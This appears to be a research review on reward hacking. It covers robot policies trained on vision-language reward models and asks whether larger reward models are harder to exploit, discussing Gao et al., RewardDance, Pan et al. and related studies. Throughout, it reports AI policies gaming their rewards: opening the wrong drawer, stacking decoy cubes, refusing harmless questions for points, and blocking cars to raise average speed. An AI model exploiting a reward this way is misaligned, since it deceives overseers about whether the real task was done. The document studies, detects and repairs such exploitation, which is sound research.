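To test the explanation beyond results they already knew, Luo and colleagues used it to make predictions about a second task before training. A robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour, so swapping the cubes' positions largely swapped which one it stacked.

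In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt. Here the robot in effect chooses between two positions, so stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target, and what matters is which of the two scores higher. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, this preference outweighed the effect of which cube was stacked. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make wrong-object stacks more common if such a decoy was in the second position, but not if the target was there. They also predicted no increase if the decoy was in the second position but training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one, which Robometer could more easily tell apart from the target.

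| Placement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in second position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy in second position | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. When the reward was the simulator's own success signal, wrong-object stacks disappeared in the first placement too, so the increase there came from Robometer. The first two rows have the same reward model, task and cubes, but swapping the cubes' positions turned a reward that taught the robot the wrong task into one that taught it the right one.

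The second row also shows that the prediction depends on choosing the right comparison. With the target in the second position, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52 on average, above the 0.34 average for all attempts. By the rule for the drawer task, these failures should have increased, but they vanished. Applying the argument requires knowing how the policy makes its choices, which may be hard to find out in a task with more than two obvious options.

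### A check before training

An engineer can use the same reasoning to test a reward model before any optimization. The starting policy makes a few hundred attempts, a person or a simulator labels the outcomes, and the reward model scores the videos. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other attempts, training will probably make them more common. In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. For RoboReward-8B, the averages were 0.95 and 0.79. On video from the real robot, Robometer's averages were 0.59 and 0.10.

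Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of starting policy, task and reward, and its predictions were all correct. They made seven of the predictions before training. The evidence is limited, though, because the nine cases cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

The check's main weakness is that someone has to think of the failure first. The engineer must decide to count opening another drawer as a separate category, and the starting policy must do it often enough to give a reliable average score. If the robot learns a new trick halfway through training, such as hiding the drawer from the camera, the check will not have covered it. Repeating the check on attempts from partly trained policies would help.

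### Putting the other drawer back

If the check predicts trouble, gentler training won't solve it. In the drawer experiments, wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point, so smaller steps only delay them. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made the problem worse, because the difference usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

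Rewriting the instruction, as Gumbsch and colleagues did, may not help either. They chose the new wording using clips from successful demonstrations, in which the robot never handles the wrong object.

The repair that worked changes the frames before Robometer scores them. After each attempt, the simulator restores the saved state for each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, and redraws the frame. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, that drawer appears unmoved and the attempt gets a low score. In the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61.

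Policies trained on this reward did about as well as those trained on the simulator's completion signal. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points. Wrong-object failures also rose, by 1.9 points, but that increase could be chance. Wrong-object stacks fell to zero in the cube placement where Robometer had raised them to 69%, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% after training on the ordinary Robometer reward.

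Control runs support the explanation. When Luo and colleagues redrew the frames without moving anything back, the robot still learned to stack the decoy, so redrawing was not what helped. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. Success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, because the robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the original 88 successes, and the rule gives no reward for such attempts.

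The repair needs a simulator that can restore past states and a list of the objects named in the instruction. The list is easy to make for "open the middle drawer" but not for "clear the table", which names none of the objects even though they all matter. The repair would also fail if the robot had to move an unnamed object out of the way first, because putting that object back could make a correct attempt look impossible.

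The small success classifier is the study's closest alternative for training on a real robot without a matching simulator. Luo and colleagues fitted it to 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task. In six runs with the classifier as the only reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could label that many videos, though each new task would need its own labels.

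## Whether larger reward models are harder or easier to exploit

How much a policy exploits its reward model depends on the reward model's size, the policy's capability and the amount of optimization (how long and hard training pushes the policy towards a higher score). Researchers have studied all three as "scale", which is partly why their results seem to conflict. A larger reward model may have fewer errors to exploit, but a more capable policy may be better at finding them. The evidence suggests that larger reward models are harder to exploit, though almost all of it comes from text and from computer-generated images and video.

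### The two arguments

Larger reward models may be harder to exploit because they make fewer errors. Fewer failures then score as high as a success, so the policy is less likely to find one that does.

Larger reward models may not be harder to exploit. Above about 8 billion parameters, larger models do not reliably make fewer errors. Even if they do, the errors they avoid may be the harmless ones. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was a frontier model when it gave full marks for a drawer that stayed closed, and Lee and colleagues warn that such scores reinforce the wrong behaviour. The number of high-scoring failures may not matter much either, because a policy needs only one that it can reach, and training leads it there.

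Larger reward models could also be easier to exploit. Engineers trust an accurate reward model, so they train for longer and check less. The longer training gives the policy time to find the remaining errors, which are subtler, so anyone who watches only a few videos will miss them.

This argument has gaps too. There is no good evidence that engineers train longer with larger reward models, and a fixed training budget would remove the effect. The remaining errors may not be subtle, as in the closed drawer example. Subtle errors may also do less damage, since a toy held just above a towel is closer to the goal than a toy left on the floor. And longer training does no more harm if the larger model takes proportionately longer to exploit.

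The two effects could cancel out, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in a standard training run, a policy has a 5% chance of finding each exploitable failure, independently of the others. With 40 such failures, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one. A better reward model with only 10 failures lowers this to 40%, but if the engineer then trains five times as long, the chance rises to 92%. The outcome depends on how fast errors decrease with reward model size compared with how much more the engineer optimizes against the model.

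### What happened with language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a reward model's size affects how easily it is exploited in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which studied text. Their policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that answered written requests. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between answers. Then they optimized the policy against each smaller model and recorded how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

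They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

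The number α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all reward models, while β fell smoothly as they grew. At the same distance from the starting policy, a larger reward model therefore gave a higher gold score, except very close to the start, where the formula probably does not hold. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5. If a larger model lowers β to 0.3, it peaks at 3.1 when d is 10.3.

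The opposite argument depends on a lot of extra training. With the larger model, the policy's gold score would not fall below 1.8, the best score reached with the smaller model, until a distance of about 21. Distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in these experiments, so the engineer would have to train about twice as long as is best for the larger model and almost five times as long as is best for the smaller one. That could happen if nobody measures true success, because the reward model's own score keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

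Larger reward models may be harder to exploit because they are more accurate. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. If VLMs with the same error are also equally robust, a larger VLM that is no more accurate on the task would be no harder to exploit.

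There are several reasons why the curves may not carry over to robots and images:

- The gold model and the smaller models all came from the GPT-3 family. A 3-billion-parameter model may share errors with the gold model that a person would notice, and the experiment would count those errors as correct.
- The reward models learned from comparisons of the policy's own answers. An off-the-shelf VLM has had no such training on the robot it judges.
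- The gold score is an average over many kinds of requests. A robot often trains on one task, where a single overrated failure can decide the result.
- The range of sizes ends at 3 billion parameters, which is about where most of the VLMs in the earlier comparisons begin.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a later study on text, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, which supports the idea that larger models are less susceptible to crude cues.

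The amount of preference data also limits how far one can safely optimize. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under simplified assumptions the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K the KL divergence from the starting policy, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3. The formula does not include the reward model's size because the limit applies to any way of using the comparisons. But the proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so it leaves out what a model has learned from its general training. The limit is therefore more relevant to reward-specific training than to an off-the-shelf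 VLM. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted dependence on M fitted the results well for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

Other results show less benefit from size. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight text reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one, which takes advantage of a known weakness such as a preference for answers without hedging. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than some 3- and 8-billion-parameter models on most types of hack. The models came from different developers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a large reward model can be easier to exploit than a small one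 with better training.

More computation per judgement may not help either. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before they answer do better on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains on their scores.

### Larger reward models for images and video

The best evidence on visual reward models comes from *RewardDance* by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025). They trained reward models of five sizes, all from the InternVL family, to compare two images made from the same prompt. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better than a reference image. They then trained image and video generators, which serve as the policies, to raise this probability.

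| Reward model | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | FLUX.1-dev images | Seedream 3.0 images | Text-to-video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | – |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 | +28% |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 | +32% |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 | +41% |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 | +45% |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 | +49% |

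The last three columns are human ratings. For images, people checked whether the key elements of 240 prompts were present, and the maximum score is 100. For video, people compared the results with those from the generator before reward training, and the score is the share judged better minus the share judged worse.

Small differences between neighbouring sizes may be chance. If each prompt either passed or failed, a score of 80 would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. But the rise from 74.9 to 84.8 with Seedream is unlikely to be chance, and the video ratings rise with every step in size. Larger reward models therefore led to better output after a realistic amount of optimization, which is a stronger result than accuracy on a fixed test set. *SoliReward*, in contrast, found that its 14B reward model separated good videos from bad ones by a smaller margin than its 8B model did.

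Wu and colleagues claim that their larger models resist reward hacking, based on the variance of the rewards during training. With the 1B and 2B models, the variance almost disappeared in the later stages, which they interpret as the generator settling on uniform, high-scoring images. With the 26B model, the variance stayed high.

High variance shows that the scores have not all become the same, but they can still be wrong. If half of a generator's images score 0.9 and the other half 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.3 whether the high-scoring images match their prompts or contain a flaw that raises their scores. In the drawer task, rewards also vary widely when a policy opens the wrong drawer in some attempts and no drawer in others.

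Low variance does not prove exploitation either, because a generator that had really learned to make excellent images would show the same loss of variance as one that had learned to exploit the reward model. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if its average is m, its variance can be no higher than m(1 − m), and this limit shrinks as m approaches 1. The standard deviation can be as high as 0.46 at an average of 0.7, but cannot exceed 0.14 at an average of 0.98.

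Wu and colleagues' variance measurements are harder to interpret because they were calculated over windows of 1,000 training steps, which presumably cover many prompts. If some prompts are harder than others, the rewards will vary even if the generator makes nearly the same image each time for a given prompt. Razin and colleagues instead define reward variance separately for each prompt, and they point out that it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the variance without changing how the reward model ranks outputs. In their analysis, low accuracy rather than low variance makes a reward model prone to hacking.

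The human ratings are better evidence, but Wu and colleagues report them only once for each size. A generator trained with the 1B model might have ended with a low score because the model's rewards never helped it much, or because its images improved at first and then got worse as it exploited the model's errors. Only the second case is overoptimization of the kind seen in text, and distinguishing the two would require ratings from several stages of training.

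The image ratings also measure only how well the images match their prompts, which is what the reward models had learned to judge. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each image reward usually captures one aspect of quality, such as beauty or agreement with the prompt, which makes it exploitable. A generator's images could match their prompts better but become less natural, and the alignment score would not show the decline.

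Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the generator. Moving from the 8B to the 26B reward model raised the human score by 1.8 points, from 65.5 to 67.3, for a version of Seedream with about a fifth of the parameters, and by 3.2 points for the full generator. The more capable policy gained more from the better reward model, and there is no sign that it cancelled the gain by exploiting errors. Adding written explanations to the 8B reward model's training data also raised the full generator's score, by 2.0 points, without making the reward model larger.

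### When the policy is larger

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported that hacking becomes less common with scale. But the study varied the size of the policy, not the reward model, and most of its rewards came from fixed rules. The policies were Qwen3-VL models that had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones.

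The simpler reward gave points for answering or refusing, depending on the question's label. The other also gave points for using the same words as a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter VLM then judged which responses hacked the reward, for example by refusing a harmless question.

| Policy size | Hacking, simpler reward | Hacking, reward with reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
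| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

With 320 test questions, the differences between the 8B and 32B policies could be due to chance, but the overall fall in hacking is clear. The choice of reward mattered about as much as size, since the 4B policy with the better reward hacked about as often as the 32B policy with the simpler one.

The scoring rules may explain why larger policies hacked less. Under the simpler reward, refusing a dangerous question earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless question earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. A policy that cannot tell the two kinds apart scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance that a question is dangerous is above one third. A larger policy that recognizes harmless questions more reliably has less reason to refuse them. In this experiment, greater capability may have made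 it easier to earn the reward without hacking.

Even so, training on the simpler reward did not improve the largest policy. The judge rated 54.9% of the 32B policy's responses as worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. One possible reason is a penalty of 0.01 points per word, so a hundred extra words cancel two thirds of the reward for a correct answer to a harmless question. With the better reward, the judge rated 26.4% of responses as worse. The judge belongs to the same model family as the policies, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may affect these rates.

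An older study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), found the opposite effect of policy size. It tested nine flawed reward functions across four simulated environments and varied the number of policy parameters by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, more capable policies earned a lower true reward, and in four of these the drop was abrupt. Longer training and finer control of the actions could also lower the true reward.

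In one case, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small policies let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road, because merging slowed the many cars already on the motorway. For example, if one car merges and all 21 cars then travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If that car stops and never arrives, while the other 20 travel at 30, the average rises to 28.6.

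In most of the environments, the flawed reward was positively correlated with the true one, and policies exploited it anyway. Pan and colleagues also found that capability helped in an Atari game where they rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies survived longer and mostly scored more points in the actual game.

The two studies are compatible if the outcome depends on which behaviour earns the most reward. In the motorway example, that behaviour was an exploit that small policies failed to find, whereas in the image questions, policies that understood the question usually earned the highest reward for a correct decision. The text experiments by Gao and colleagues fall in between. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its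 apparent and true reward was about the same.

For a robot, this means a reward model can be safe with one policy and unsafe with another. A clumsy arm that can't hide a drawer from the camera or pull the wrong one open can't exploit a reward model that overrates these outcomes, but a more dexterous arm might. Neither study shows how the size of the reward model would change this.

### What the robot experiments leave open

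Baumli and colleagues came closest to testing whether a reward model's size affects how easily it is exploited when they trained agents on rewards from CLIP-style models of different sizes. They did not observe reward hacking "within the training budget", by which they mean that the true reward never fell while the VLM reward kept rising.

This is useful evidence that such rewards can hold up through an ordinary training run, at least for finding and moving household objects or opening apps. It is weak evidence about longer runs, because a policy that has not yet reached the peak of Gao's curve looks the same as one that will never decline. Their definition also misses exploitation that grows alongside success, as the wrong-object failures did in the drawer task of Luo and colleagues. A similar error in the household tasks could have slowed the agents' improvement without making the return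 fall.

No robotics study appears to have varied the size of the reward model and then kept training until the true success rate peaked or clearly levelled off. The drawer task would suit such an experiment because the simulator records which drawer moved and a suitable starting policy exists. The reward models could be the 4B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, with the same prompt and method of reading the score. Each would train two policies of different sizes, with at least five runs per combination. Further runs trained on the simulator's completion signal would show how many wrong-drawer failures occur without a reward model.

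Training should last perhaps ten times as long as in the original drawer study, or about 50,000 attempts per run. The 30 runs with a VLM reward would then produce 1.5 million attempts to score, which would take a lot of compute but is feasible in simulation. At regular intervals, the researchers would record the true success rate, the rate of wrong-drawer failures and the distance from the starting policy. A person should also watch the highest-scoring videos, since a policy may fail in a way that nobody has thought to count.

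If larger reward models are harder to exploit, policies trained with them should reach a higher peak in true success and have fewer wrong-drawer failures after the same amount of training. To test the opposite argument, the researchers would also need a stopping rule that an engineer without ground truth could use, such as stopping when the VLM's score levels off. If the 32B model's score keeps rising for much longer than a smaller model's, its policy would train for longer under this rule. That policy could then end up worse than the smaller model's, even if it was better whenever the two had trained for the same number of steps.

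To separate the effect of size from that of accuracy, researchers could fine-tune the 4B model until it is as accurate as the 32B model on the starting policy's attempts, then train a policy on each. If the two models are equally hard to exploit, an engineer could get the same protection by labelling more attempts instead of using a larger model. If the 4B model fails sooner, size protects against failures that the starting policy does not yet produce, which an accuracy test on that policy's attempts could not reveal.
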